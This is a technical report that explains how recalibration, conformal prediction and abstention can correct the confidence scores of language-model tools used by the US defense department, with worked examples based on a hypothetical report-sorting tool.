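# Recalibration, conformal prediction and abstention for defense language-model tools

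## What defense language-model tools do and what their confidence scores mean

A language model is a program that predicts text by computing a probability for each possible continuation of a passage. Military and intelligence organizations now use these models to sort incoming reports, answer questions about policy and procedure, and summarize documents. Some of the answers are wrong, and users who cannot check every answer need to know how far to trust each one. A tool can attach a *confidence score* to an answer, a number that should rise with the chance that the answer is correct. In practice, these scores often do not match the model's actual accuracy.

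Three kinds of statistical correction address the mismatch without retraining the model. They are called *post-hoc* because they work on a finished model's outputs. Recalibration, or rescaling, adjusts confidence scores to match how often answers are observed to be correct. Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a list that contains the correct answer at a chosen long-run rate. Abstention withholds answers that are too likely to be wrong, usually so that a human analyst handles the query. All three rely on past cases with known answers, so the main question for military use is whether their guarantees still hold for new cases. Little published work tests this on defense tools, and most of the evidence comes from other fields.

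### The tools in use

The largest deployment is GenAI.mil, a portal that gives staff of the US Department of Defense (the Department of War, as the current administration calls it) access to commercial models. It opened on December 9, 2025 with one model, Google's Gemini (Nextgov 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). On August 31, 2026, the department added OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). A contract dispute had derailed plans to add Anthropic's Claude. The models are accredited for sensitive but unclassified data. James Mazol, a senior research official, told a conference that the department also plans to put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks (Harper 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*).

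The department's own figures for the number of GenAI.mil users do not all agree. Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* put the total above one million two months after launch. In June, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which runs the department's AI programs, gave 1.6 million (CDAO, 2026). On September 22, Mazol gave 1.7 million out of 3 million personnel, about half a million of whom use generative AI nearly every day. A day later, the office's head, Cameron Stanley, spoke of up to 2 million users a week, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. The total of 1.7 million is the safer number because it fits the earlier counts, and weekly users cannot outnumber everyone who has ever used the portal.

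The Department of War release on ChatGPT describes the tool's purpose as document-heavy unclassified work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Pentagon and OpenAI officials told Nextgov that they do not want the portal's models used for combat. An OpenAI official suggested uses such as reconciling supply and maintenance updates or drafting transportation requirements. These are a supplier's suggestions, and they do not show that anyone yet uses the product well for such work.

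Narrower tools sit beside the general assistants, and some of them do the jobs that matter most for confidence scores:

- **Question answering.** GAMECHANGER, a search tool over more than 50,000 defense policy documents, moved into GenAI.mil in June 2026. The Army's recruiters have a chatbot, Staff Sgt. Star, that draws on approved process guidance and can tell them which waiver an applicant needs, as MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes. A further Army tool, VictorBot, was still in development in April 2026; it answers soldiers' questions on matters such as configuring electromagnetic warfare systems, according to Semafor's *The US Army is developing its own chatbot* (2026), which relays reporting by WIRED.
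- **Sorting and summarizing.** Marines on a deployment in Asia tried a generative tool on thousands of open-source items (news articles, reports, images, videos), and one captain used language models to translate and summarize foreign news. OODA Loop's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military* reproduces the account. The National Security Agency wants AI to help its analysts sift large stores of data, though DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, describes an aim and no fielded product.

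The people who build or run these tools claim large gains in speed. CDAO says GAMECHANGER often cuts research from months to hours. The Army captain whose team built an agent for writing spot reports told an industry conference that it cut the process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Both claims may well be true, but neither source gives an error rate, so the speed gains could come with more mistakes. Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* points out that users can now get "a first, second and third opinion" from the three models on GenAI.mil. Comparing answers is sensible, but users still don't know how often all three models agree and are wrong.

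### A tool that sorts reports

A hypothetical tool reads 2,000 reports a day and assigns each one to a category: supply, maintenance, personnel, cyber, maritime activity or air activity. It picks the correct category for 80% of the reports, but its confidence scores average 92%. An analyst who took those scores at face value would expect 160 misfiled reports a day, but the tool misfiles 400.

Analysts have also labeled 1,500 past reports with their correct categories. The model did not train on these reports, so they can serve as a *calibration set*, the cases an organization uses to fit a correction or a threshold. The tool gets about 1,200 of them right and 300 wrong.

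### From logits to a confidence score

A language model works through text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes one raw number for every token that could come next. This number is a *logit*; it can be positive or negative, and a higher one means a likelier token. A function called *softmax* turns logits into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

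$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of option $i$ and $p_i$ its probability. Suppose the report sorter prompts the model to reply with one of six code letters and keeps only the logits of those letters. For one report, the logits might be 5.0 for supply, 2.0 for maintenance, 1.0 for personnel, 0.5 for cyber, and 0 each for maritime and air activity. Their exponentials are 148.4, 7.4, 2.7, 1.6, 1 and 1, which add up to about 162. Supply therefore gets 148.4/162, or 91.5%. Maintenance gets 4.6%, and the other four share the remaining 3.9%. The tool files the report under supply and displays 91.5% as its confidence score.

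The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to all six logits would leave every probability unchanged, while an option whose logit is 3 higher than another's is always about 20 times as probable. The probabilities also add up to 100% even when a report belongs in none of the six categories, so the tool may assign most of the probability to one category for a report about a flooded barracks road.

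The 91.5% score shows only how the model divides its probability among six letters. Labeled cases are needed to check whether the model is right on 91.5% of the reports with that score. Free text is harder to score because a summary has no short list of possible answers and the model can phrase the same correct statement in many ways. The probability of one exact wording is therefore a poor guide to whether its content is true.

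Checking a confidence score against outcomes also requires a right answer. In *From Reliability to Fit*, written for the US Army War College, Pfaff (2026) counts calibration among the grounds for trusting a system that describes the current state of targeting, maintenance or logistics. He argues that such indicators help least when a system produces plans or assessments of enemy intent, because nobody can know in advance whether these are true and people may still dispute them afterwards. He reports no test of this argument, but the distinction is real. Analysts who can agree that a report concerns maintenance may never agree that a recommended course of action was correct.

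### Calibration and ranking ability

A score is *calibrated* when it matches how often answers are correct, so about 80% of the answers scored 80% are correct, and likewise at every other value. *Ranking ability* is how well the score puts correct answers above wrong ones, whatever its numerical values. A common measure of it is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. It is 0.5 for a score that carries no information and 1 for a score that puts every correct answer above every wrong one.

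A score can have either property without the other. The table gives three possible scores for the same 100 sorted reports, of which 80 are in the correct category.

| Score | Values on the 100 reports | Calibrated? | Ranking ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat | 80% on every report | Yes | 0.50 |
| Inflated | 98% on the 80 correct answers, 90% on the 20 wrong ones | No: no answer scored 90% is correct | 1.00 |
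| Graded | 96% on 50 reports (48 correct), 64% on the other 50 (32 correct) | Yes | 0.75 |

The flat score is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help an analyst choose which reports to recheck. With the inflated score, an analyst who rechecks the 20 lowest-scored reports finds every error, even though the displayed numbers are badly wrong. The graded score falls between the two, since rechecking the lower-scored half of the reports catches 18 of the 20 errors.

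The inflated score is also easier to repair than the flat one. If the tool displayed 100% in place of 98% and 0% in place of 90%, the inflated score would become calibrated and keep its order. Relabeling can't fix the flat score, because equal scores would stay equal. An organization whose score ranks poorly therefore needs a better score, since rescaling can only calibrate the one it has.

### Measuring the mismatch

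The usual summary of miscalibration is the *expected calibration error*. It sorts the cases into groups, or bins, by score. In each bin it takes the gap between the average score and the share of correct answers, then averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{share correct}_b - \text{average score}_b\bigr|$$

In an example of ten reports from the sorting tool, five have a score of 98% and all five are correct, while the other five have a score of 86% and three are correct. The average score is 92% and 80% of the reports are correct, which matches the tool's overall figures. The gap between score and accuracy is 0.02 in the first bin and 0.26 in the second. Each bin holds half the reports, so the expected calibration error is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.26 = 0.14.

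That is more than the 0.12 difference between 92% and 80%, because the slight underconfidence in the first bin does not offset the overconfidence in the second. If all ten reports had gone into a single bin, the result would have been 0.12. The measure thus depends on how the evaluator draws the bins, and two published figures are hard to compare unless the bins match.

The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the score and the outcome, with the outcome set to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

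$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i - y_i)^2$$

For the same ten reports, the five correct answers at 98% contribute 0.02² each, the three correct answers at 86% contribute 0.14² each, and the two wrong answers contribute 0.86² each. The total is 0.002 + 0.0588 + 1.4792 = 1.54, so the average is 0.154, where lower is better. Another version sums the squared errors over all six categories and gives different values, so readers need to know which version a supplier reports.

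The Brier score responds to ranking ability as well as to calibration. A tool that displayed 80% on all ten reports would have an expected calibration error of zero but a Brier score of 0.160, slightly worse than the original tool's 0.154. The original tool overstates its confidence, but it scores better because it gives lower scores to the less reliable half of the reports. Replacing 98% with 100% and 86% with 60%, the observed frequencies, would lower the Brier score to 0.120. Miscalibration therefore accounts for 0.034 of the original 0.154, and no rescaling of these two values can reduce the remaining 0.120. The ten cases only illustrate the arithmetic, since they are far too few to fit a correction on.

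### What each correction would change

Rescaling would lower the report sorter's average stated confidence from 92% to about 80% without changing any report's category. Prediction sets would replace the single category with a list, often one category for a clear report and several for a doubtful one. About 95% of the lists, or another share chosen beforehand, would contain the correct category. Abstention would pass the most doubtful reports to analysts unsorted. Fewer than 20% of the reports the tool still sorts would then be wrong, provided the confidence score tends to be higher for correctly sorted reports.

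"Coverage" means different things in research on conformal prediction and research on abstention. In conformal prediction, it is the share of cases whose prediction set contains the correct answer. In research on abstention, also called selective prediction, it is the share of queries that the tool answers. A supplier's promise of "95% coverage" for the report sorter could therefore mean that 1,900 of the day's 2,000 prediction sets contain the right category, or that the tool files 1,900 of the 2,000 reports, with no promise about how many it files correctly. A tool can reach 100% coverage in the first sense by listing all six categories every time, and in the second by never abstaining.

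In this report, *set coverage* is the share of cases whose prediction set contains the correct answer. *Answer rate* is the share of queries that the tool answers, and *selective risk* is the error rate among answered queries. *Deferral* is abstention that passes the query to a human analyst. *Refusal*, which is separate from deferral, means withholding an answer on policy grounds, whatever the model's confidence. If the sorter filed 1,400 of its 2,000 daily reports, 70 of them incorrectly, and deferred the other 600, its answer rate would be 70% and its selective risk would be 5%.

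## Collecting labeled cases and choosing a confidence signal

Recalibration, conformal prediction and abstention cannot make up for wrong labels on past cases or a poor confidence score. Defense researchers have published a fair amount on building sets of labeled cases but very little on comparing confidence scores, so the evidence on labels is partly military, while the comparisons of scores come from trivia questions, school mathematics, programming problems and census data.

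### Deciding what a label means

An organization has to choose the unit it will judge. For the report sorter this is one report, and for a question-answering tool it is one question with its answer. Summaries usually need to be judged claim by claim, because a summary with one false date is neither right nor wrong as a whole. The choice of unit changes the error rate. If a tool writes ten summaries of ten claims each, and five of them contain one false claim each, a supplier could honestly quote an error rate of 5% of claims or 50% of summaries.

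Labelers also need a written rule for what counts as correct. A report about a fuel truck with a broken axle could go under supply or maintenance, and without a rule, analysts will label such reports differently. Longer answers, such as plans, are harder to label. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, grades plans against criteria that experts wrote and gives no credit for fluent prose. Plans from COA-GPT, a system that generates courses of action, were judged by their results in simulated engagements. A plan could win the simulation and still violate doctrine, so the two rules could give it opposite labels.

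Even the answer format matters. *SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple-choice and free-text questions built from US doctrine and defense news. GPT-5 picked the right option on 92% of the multiple-choice questions, but its free-text answers averaged 73 out of 100 for correctness. The free-text score came from a judge model, meaning a language model that grades answers, and is on a different scale, so the 19-point gap has no exact meaning. It is still a good reason not to fit a correction on multiple-choice answers and then apply it to free text.

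A guarantee also applies to only one stream of queries. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, define calibration relative to a population and point out that one set of scores generally can't be calibrated to several populations at once. For the sorter, the stream might be all English-language reports that reach one headquarters over its unclassified network. Benchmark questions are rarely a random draw from such a stream. Park and colleagues kept a multiple-choice question only if GPT-5 rated it at least 4 out of 5 for difficulty, so their test doesn't measure accuracy on the questions staff ask. Benchmarks can also be too easy. *WARBENCH* (2026) warns that a model with high accuracy on a wargaming test with perfect information may fail on field hardware in combat.

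### Where labels come from in defense work

Analysts are the obvious source of labels for the sorter. Labeling 1,500 reports at two minutes each takes 50 hours, and getting a second opinion on each doubles that. The labels can arrive within days, but only people cleared to read the reports can supply them, which usually rules out a commercial labeling firm. Analysts should record the correct category, not just whether the tool was right, because the category stays valid when a supplier updates the model and its answers may change.

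Analysts will disagree, and the organization can measure how often. HRDAG's *Data coding and inter-rater reliability (IRR)* describes the usual method in human rights work: several coders read the same document and compare what they record. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* examines a harder task, rating the quality of intelligence reports under Intelligence Community Directive 203, the US standards for analytic work. It argues that training can substantially improve raters' agreement with each other and with experts, so training labelers before they start is probably worth the time.

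Disagreement between human labelers also limits what a comparison with their labels can prove. Air University's *Trustworthy Integration of Large Language Models* summarizes a 2025 thesis by Andrew Keith, who had ChatGPT and DeepSeek categorize political objectives in past wars. ChatGPT matched a human research team in 60% of cases and DeepSeek in 53%. The remaining 40% and 47% may not all be model errors, because a second human team might also have disagreed with the first in some cases.

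Later events can supply labels too, for instance when a tool predicts a shortage of parts and the shortage does or doesn't occur. These labels are inexpensive if someone already records the events, but they may take months to arrive, and the records may be on a network that the tool's owners can't access. People can also dispute whether an event fits a loosely worded prediction. Staff also act on the warnings, and if they prevent a shortage by shipping parts early, a good warning looks like a false one. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with the same problem in neurology, where treatment decisions determine which patients have an observable recovery. It uses ordinary accuracy measures for the certain cases and experts' judgments of what would have happened for the rest. Like other human labels, those judgments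 are expensive, and experts can disagree about them.

Doctrine and reference documents provide answers immediately, though a revision of the manual may change them. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026) tested 21 commercial models on 519 prompts based on the Law of War, the Rules of Engagement and the Joint Ethics Regulation. The cost of a test set depends on how much work experts do. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025), written by employees of a supplier of military language models, distinguishes three grades of test set. Experts write every question and answer in a "gold" set without AI help. In a "silver" set, they verify material that AI helped to produce. No military expert has reviewed a "bronze" set.

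Gold labels are the most trustworthy, but they are so much more expensive that there may be too few of them. The EdgeRunner team's only gold set has 142 questions on cyber operations. The team's model had 39% more error on them than GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.42). On 5,000 silver questions, a difference of only 5% was statistically significant. A large set of verified labels is often a better use of money than a small gold set, provided the verification is strict.

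Expert review isn't always strict. Park and colleagues generated 8,163 open-ended questions from 1,200 passages, kept 2,638 after GPT-5 screened them, and asked five practitioners from a defense company to audit 400 items across both formats. Every item passed, but an item could fail one criterion and still pass. Factual correctness was one of the criteria, so we can't tell from the audit how many of the reference answers are wrong.

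Secrecy limits these sets as well. Park and colleagues used public, mostly American documents and acknowledge that these cover classified procedures less well. FitzGerald and colleagues keep their test sets hidden for national security reasons, although US service members and civil servants may ask to audit them. A commercial model may well have been trained on public doctrine, which would make the model look more accurate than it is on internal documents.

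### What wrong labels do to the error rate

Suppose analysts choose the wrong category for 5% of reports, at random. In a sample of 500 reports, the sorter gets 400 right, and the analysts' mistakes make 20 of these look wrong. A labeling mistake can also hide a real error, but only if the analyst happens to choose the same wrong category as the tool. With five wrong categories available, this happens for about 1 of the 100 misfiled reports. The analysts therefore count 20 + 99 = 119 errors, and the measured error rate is 23.8% when the true rate is 20%. In general, with a true error rate $e$ and a labeling error rate $\eta$,

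$$\text{measured error} = (1-e)\,\eta + e\left(1-\frac{\eta}{5}\right).$$

Labeling mistakes distort the measured risk more when the tool makes fewer errors. When the sorter defers 600 reports a day, its selective risk is 5%. The same labeling mistakes would raise the measured risk to 9.7%, so a commander who required 5% or less would reject a tool that meets the requirement.

Labeling mistakes can also make the tool look more accurate than it is. If analysts see the tool's category before choosing their own, and accept it for one in ten of the reports it misfiled, they count 90 errors instead of 100 and measure an error rate of 18% instead of 20%. Hiding the tool's answer from labelers prevents this.

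Double labeling gives a rough estimate of $\eta$. Two analysts who each independently err on 5% of reports will disagree on nearly 10%, and a third can settle the disputed cases. Comparing labels won't reveal a misreading of a category definition that all the analysts share. A judge model's grading mistakes are also label errors, so people should regrade a random sample of its verdicts.

### When only the deferred reports get labels

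An organization that already runs the sorter gets labels from daily work, but only for the cases on which the tool was least sure. Analysts assign a category to each of the 600 deferred reports, and nobody rechecks the 1,400 that the tool filed. Of the day's 400 wrong categories, 330 are among the deferred reports and 70 among the filed ones, so the labeled reports have an error rate of 55%. If the error rate among filed reports rose from 5% to 15%, these labels would not change.

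Statisticians call these *selective labels* because an earlier decision determines which cases receive a label. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of heart patients, connects the problem to 1983 work on diagnostic tests, where doctors confirm the disease only in patients they choose to examine further. It also cites evidence that scoring a model only on patients with observed labels can substantially bias estimates of its performance in use. The evidence is medical, but the same arithmetic applies to the sorter. The tool's own confidence can't replace the missing labels. As *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out, nobody can assess accuracy on the unlabeled cases, so nobody can check whether the confidence is reliable there.

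The remedy is to label a random sample of the filed reports and record each report's chance of being selected. Suppose analysts check 100 of the 1,400 filed reports and find 5 errors. Each checked report represents 14 filed reports, so the estimate is 70 errors among the filed reports. Adding the 330 errors among the deferred reports gives 400 out of 2,000, the correct 20%. Pooling the 700 labeled reports without weighting them would give 335 errors and a rate of 48%. The sampling has to continue after fielding because the old labels will not reveal new errors.

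### Drawing and splitting the 1,500 reports

The sorter's 1,500 labeled reports are a random sample of the about 180,000 it received over 90 days. Each report had a 1 in 120 chance of selection, regardless of how the sorter handled it. Random sampling avoids the bias of picking recent, interesting or easily shared reports, but it leaves few examples of rare categories. If 2% of reports concern cyber incidents, the sample contains about 30 of them, and the organization should draw extra cyber reports if it wants a separate guarantee for that category.

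The team then shuffles the 1,500 reports and splits them into three parts of 500, each with about 400 correct answers and 100 wrong ones:

- **Rescaling set.** The team compares confidence signals and fits the rescaling on these reports.
- **Threshold set.** With the rescaled score fixed, these reports determine the cutoffs for prediction sets and abstention.
- **Test set.** The team uses these reports once, to measure how the finished procedure performs.

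The cases used to fit a procedure can't also be used to test it, because the procedure can fit chance patterns in those cases. In the extreme case, a lookup table could assign 100% to the 400 correct answers in the rescaling set and 0% to the 100 wrong ones. Its calibration error on those reports would be zero, but it would have no score for any other report. The risk is small for temperature scaling, which fits only one number, and much larger when a team tries dozens of thresholds and keeps the best.

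The threshold set must be separate from the rescaling set for a related reason. Campos, Farinhas and colleagues state in *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* that the calibration set (here, the threshold set) must be independent of the data used to train the predictor, and a fitted rescaling is in effect part of the predictor. They consider about 1,000 calibration cases reasonable for most purposes. With only 500, the long-run guarantee still holds, but the set coverage from a single threshold set will vary more around its target.

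Near-copies should all go into the same part of the data. If five follow-up messages about the same fuel spill are spread across different parts, the test will partly measure recognition of old reports. FitzGerald and colleagues looked for exact and approximate matches between their training and test questions and removed those they found.

Conformal prediction assumes exchangeability, meaning that the order of the old and new cases carries no information. Shuffling makes this true among the three parts, so the test shows whether the procedure works on reports like those of the past 90 days. The cases can also be split by time, with the first month for rescaling, the second for thresholds and the third for testing. The test result then includes the effect of any change between months, which makes it a better forecast of the next month but a less clean check of the method. The sorter's team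 uses the random split and will need a later batch of labels to see how the results change over time.

### Four confidence signals

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 scoring methods on five models. The table gives the ranking ability (0.5 is chance) of some of these methods on TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions. The paper did not test checking against sources.

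| Signal | Access needed | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-1.7B | DeepSeek-V3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the whole answer | Token probabilities | 0.60 | 0.68 | No result |
| Stated confidence | Answer text | 0.52 | 0.58 | No result |
| Agreement: semantic entropy | Several answers and their probabilities | 0.81 | 0.70 | No result |
| Agreement: average similarity | Several answers | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

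The model already computes **token probabilities**, but the supplier has to expose them. Ashby, Nguyen and Luo note in *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models* that closed models don't always provide them. Token probabilities suit a fixed list of answers, such as the sorter's six letters. Cruz and colleagues tested 17 models on questions about census respondents and found that these probabilities ranked outcomes well but were badly calibrated, and that models trained to follow instructions were overconfident. Token probabilities are weaker for free text, where they depend on the exact wording and, according to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), on the length of the answer.

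**Stated confidence** is the number a model gives when a prompt asks how likely its answer is to be correct. It works through any chat window and needs at most one extra query. In the census tests, instruction-trained models' stated confidence was considerably better calibrated than their token probabilities but slightly worse at ranking. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that prompting alone doesn't consistently remove overconfidence. On Llama-3.2-3B, stated confidence was barely better than guessing. That model is tiny by current standards, and Ou and colleagues found that self-assessment improved with size, so the result may be too pessimistic for the models that defense staff use.

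**Agreement across repeated samples** requires the tool to answer the same query several times. If the sorter chooses supply in eight runs out of ten, its score is 80%. Free text first needs a way to tell when two answers mean the same thing. *Semantic entropy* does this with a second model that judges whether one statement follows from another. Two answers go into the same group only if each follows from the other. The method then computes

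$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of group $c$. The original version weights answers by their token probabilities, while a simpler one just counts them. Suppose that seven of ten answers name depot A as a convoy's origin, two name depot B and one names depot C. The entropy is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed, so a higher value means less confidence.

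Agreement did best on the small Llama model, but its advantage nearly disappeared on Qwen3-1.7B. Ou and colleagues conclude that two agreement measures perform best overall, but their ranking averages only the four small models. On DeepSeek-V3, the one large model, most agreement scores reached about 0.57 on trivia and 0.68 on school mathematics, and fell below 0.5 on programming. The trivia result is probably weak because a strong model repeats its wrong answers almost as consistently as its right ones, which is also a problem when entropy is used to choose which queries to withhold. A method that combines agreement with self-assessment reached 0.81 on the mathematics problems, but only 0.58 on trivia.

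Agreement scores still need rescaling. On Llama-3.2-3B, semantic entropy had a ranking ability of 0.81 but an expected calibration error of 0.31. The average entropy of the token probabilities had a calibration error of only 0.06, but its ranking ability was 0.59. A review of 106 papers on conformal prediction by Ashby and colleagues also supports using agreement. Contrary to their expectations, methods without logits came closer to the target set coverage and produced smaller prediction sets than methods with logits, especially for free text. Measuring agreement can take a lot of computation for long answers. *SeSE* (2025) describes a version that asks several questions about each claim and averages their entropies. With ten claims, three questions per claim and five answers per question, checking one summary requires generating 150 answers.

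**Checking against sources** means testing whether a document supports the answer. It requires the documents, a search tool that finds the right passage, and a person or second model to compare the passage with the answer, but no access to the model's internals. It suits policy questions and claims in summaries, where there is a text to compare. The check doesn't test whether the source is true, so an answer that faithfully repeats an outdated manual or a deceptive report will pass. The intelligence standards require model output to be traceable to its sources, but Air University still lists how to verify this as an open research question.

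For the sorter, token probabilities are the natural signal to try first because the answer list is fixed and the team can read the logits. The team can also run each of the 500 reports in the rescaling set ten times to test whether agreement between runs ranks the answers better than token probabilities do. Using agreement would raise the daily load from 2,000 model runs to 20,000, which is justified only if the gain is large.

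## Rescaling confidence with temperature scaling and its alternatives

The sorting tool displays an average confidence of 92% but files only 80% of reports correctly. Rescaling narrows this gap with a formula that corrects each raw score. The team fits the formula on the 500 reports in its rescaling set. The best-known version, temperature scaling, fits a single number. The alternatives can correct more kinds of error, but some of them need more labeled cases. None of the tests described below used defense data; they covered image recognition, news articles, trivia, school mathematics and program code.

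### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 pushes them apart. For example, suppose a question has three options whose logits are 4, 2 and 1. At temperature 1, the exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, so the top option gets 54.6/64.7, or 0.84. At temperature 2, the logits become 2, 1 and 0.5 and their exponentials are 7.4, 2.7 and 1.6, so the top option gets 0.63.

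The top option stays on top at any temperature, so the tool's answers don't change. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that no other correction that is linear in the logits has this property. They also show that a team can get exactly the same result without logits by raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and dividing by the new total. This helps when a supplier exposes probabilities for every option but not logits.

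To choose $T$, the team minimizes the *negative log-likelihood* on labeled cases:

$$L(T) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_{y_i}(T)$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct option for case $i$. The loss is small when the correct option has a high probability and large when the model is confidently wrong. In the three-option example, the loss at temperature 1 is 0.17 if the first option is correct and 2.17 if the second is. Raising the temperature to 2 increases the first loss slightly, to 0.46, and reduces the second by more, to 1.46.

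Suppose ten questions have these same logits, and the first option is correct on six of them and the second on four. The average loss is 0.97 at temperature 1 and 0.86 at temperature 2, so the higher temperature fits better. If the first option were correct on eight, the losses would be 0.57 and 0.66 respectively, and temperature 1 would fit better. Mattei and Loureiro show that the loss is convex in $1/T$, so a simple search can't get stuck at a false minimum.

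The fit can still fail if the model makes no mistakes on the calibration set, because the loss then keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, and the rescaled tool would report 100% confidence in everything. This is a risk for a very accurate tool with a small calibration set, but not for the sorter, which gets about 100 of the 500 reports wrong. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1, so that rescaling can't raise confidence.

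Minimizing the loss also doesn't guarantee that average confidence equals accuracy. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) chooses the temperature that makes the two match. A large difference between this temperature and the one that minimizes the loss would suggest that a single number can't describe the miscalibration.

Suppose the fit gives the sorter a temperature of 1.5, and its average confidence falls to about 80%. The report that had 91.5% for supply now has 75%, and the sorter still files it under supply.

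Temperature scaling is less straightforward for free text because the tool applies the temperature separately at each token. Mattei and Loureiro construct a toy two-token model in which raising the temperature sometimes makes the whole output more predictable. They don't know how often this happens in real models, but a team should check calibration on whole answers.

### Platt scaling, histogram binning and isotonic regression

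Temperature scaling over several options requires a probability for each option and a record of which one was correct. Other methods need only one score per answer and a record of whether the answer was right, so they also work with agreement between repeated runs or any other signal that produces a single number.

To compare the methods, suppose the sorter's 500 rescaling reports fall into five groups of 100, and all reports in a group have the same raw score. The table shows the score each method would display. It also includes temperature scaling applied to the single score instead of the six logits.

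| Raw score | Share correct | Temperature on the single score | Platt | Histogram | Isotonic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 97% | 93% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| 97% | 88% | 88% | 91% | 88% | 89% |
| 94% | 90% | 83% | 83% | 90% | 89% |
| 89% | 70% | 77% | 72% | 70% | 70% |
| 81% | 55% | 70% | 56% | 55% | 55% |

**Platt scaling** fits two numbers, a slope $a$ and a bias $b$, by minimizing the same kind of loss:

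$$q = \sigma\bigl(a \cdot \text{logit}(s) + b\bigr), \qquad \text{logit}(s) = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The raw score is $s$ and the corrected score is $q$. Setting $b$ to zero and $a$ to $1/T$ gives temperature scaling of a single score. For the five groups, the best single temperature is 1.74, which leaves the displayed confidence too low for the highest scores and much too high for the lowest. Platt scaling, with a fitted slope of 1.04 and a bias of −1.25, reduces the average gap between score and accuracy from 12 points to under 3. Temperature scaling leaves a gap of more than 6 points.

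A fitted slope near or below zero is a warning sign that the calibration error alone does not show. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) asked models whether their own answers to mathematics problems were true, and used the probability of "True" as a score. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct on one dataset, the slope was −0.30, so a higher raw score led to a lower corrected one, yet the calibration error fell by 45%. For a DeepSeek reasoning model, the slope was 0.022, which makes the corrected score almost the same for every answer, yet the error fell by 95%.

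**Histogram binning** divides the scores into bins and replaces each score with the share of correct answers in its bin. If $k_m$ of the $n_m$ cases in bin $m$ are correct, every score in that bin becomes $k_m/n_m$. The method can follow any pattern of miscalibration, but each bin needs enough cases. With 100 reports per bin, a measured accuracy of 70% is uncertain by about 9 points either way. In the table, the reports scored 94% end up with higher scores than those scored 97%. The tool could really be more accurate on the reports it scored 94%, but with bins of this size the reversal is more likely to be chance.

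**Isotonic regression** prevents such reversals. It finds the non-decreasing set of values with the smallest squared error:

$$\min_{q}\sum_i (q_i - y_i)^2 \quad \text{subject to } q_i \le q_j \text{ whenever } s_i \le s_j,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In practice the program goes through the cases in order of raw score and, wherever a higher-scored group has a lower share correct than the group below it, merges the two. The 97% and 94% groups had 88 and 90 correct answers, so both get 178/200, or 89%. The method chooses its own bins, which saves the team a decision but also lets it fit noise when there are few cases. Long runs of identical output scores, and jumps that rest on a handful of cases, are signs of trouble.

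Histogram binning matches the second column exactly because it copies that column, so the match is no evidence that it would do best on new reports.

### Venn-Abers prediction

Isotonic regression doesn't show how much its output depends on a few cases. Venn-Abers prediction fits the regression twice for each new answer, once with the answer added to the calibration set as wrong, which gives a probability $p_0$, and once with it added as right, which gives $p_1$. If the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, one of the two probabilities is calibrated, but nobody can tell which until the true label is known.

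A report with a raw score of 89% falls in a group with 70 correct answers out of 100. Adding a wrong answer gives 70/101, or 69.3%, and adding a right one gives 71/101, or 70.3%. If the group had only ten reports, seven of them correct, the range would be 63.6% to 72.7%. A wide range is a useful sign that the calibration set has few similar cases. It isn't a confidence interval for the tool's accuracy, although an analyst could easily mistake it for one.

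Giovannotti and Gammerman (2024), in *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering*, tested the method on yes/no questions about short passages. They combine the two values into one:

$$p = \frac{p_1}{1 - p_0 + p_1}$$

Venn-Abers gave a range of 49.3% to 50.7%, and a combined value of 50%, on whether a rock band has two singers, a question its passage left ambiguous. The paper reports that Venn-Abers beats temperature scaling and that its results don't depend on the temperature of the original model. It leaves questions with more than two possible answers to future work. The sorter could still use the method on the yes/no question of whether its top category is correct, but it would then have no corrected probabilities for the other five.

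### When only a stated percentage is available

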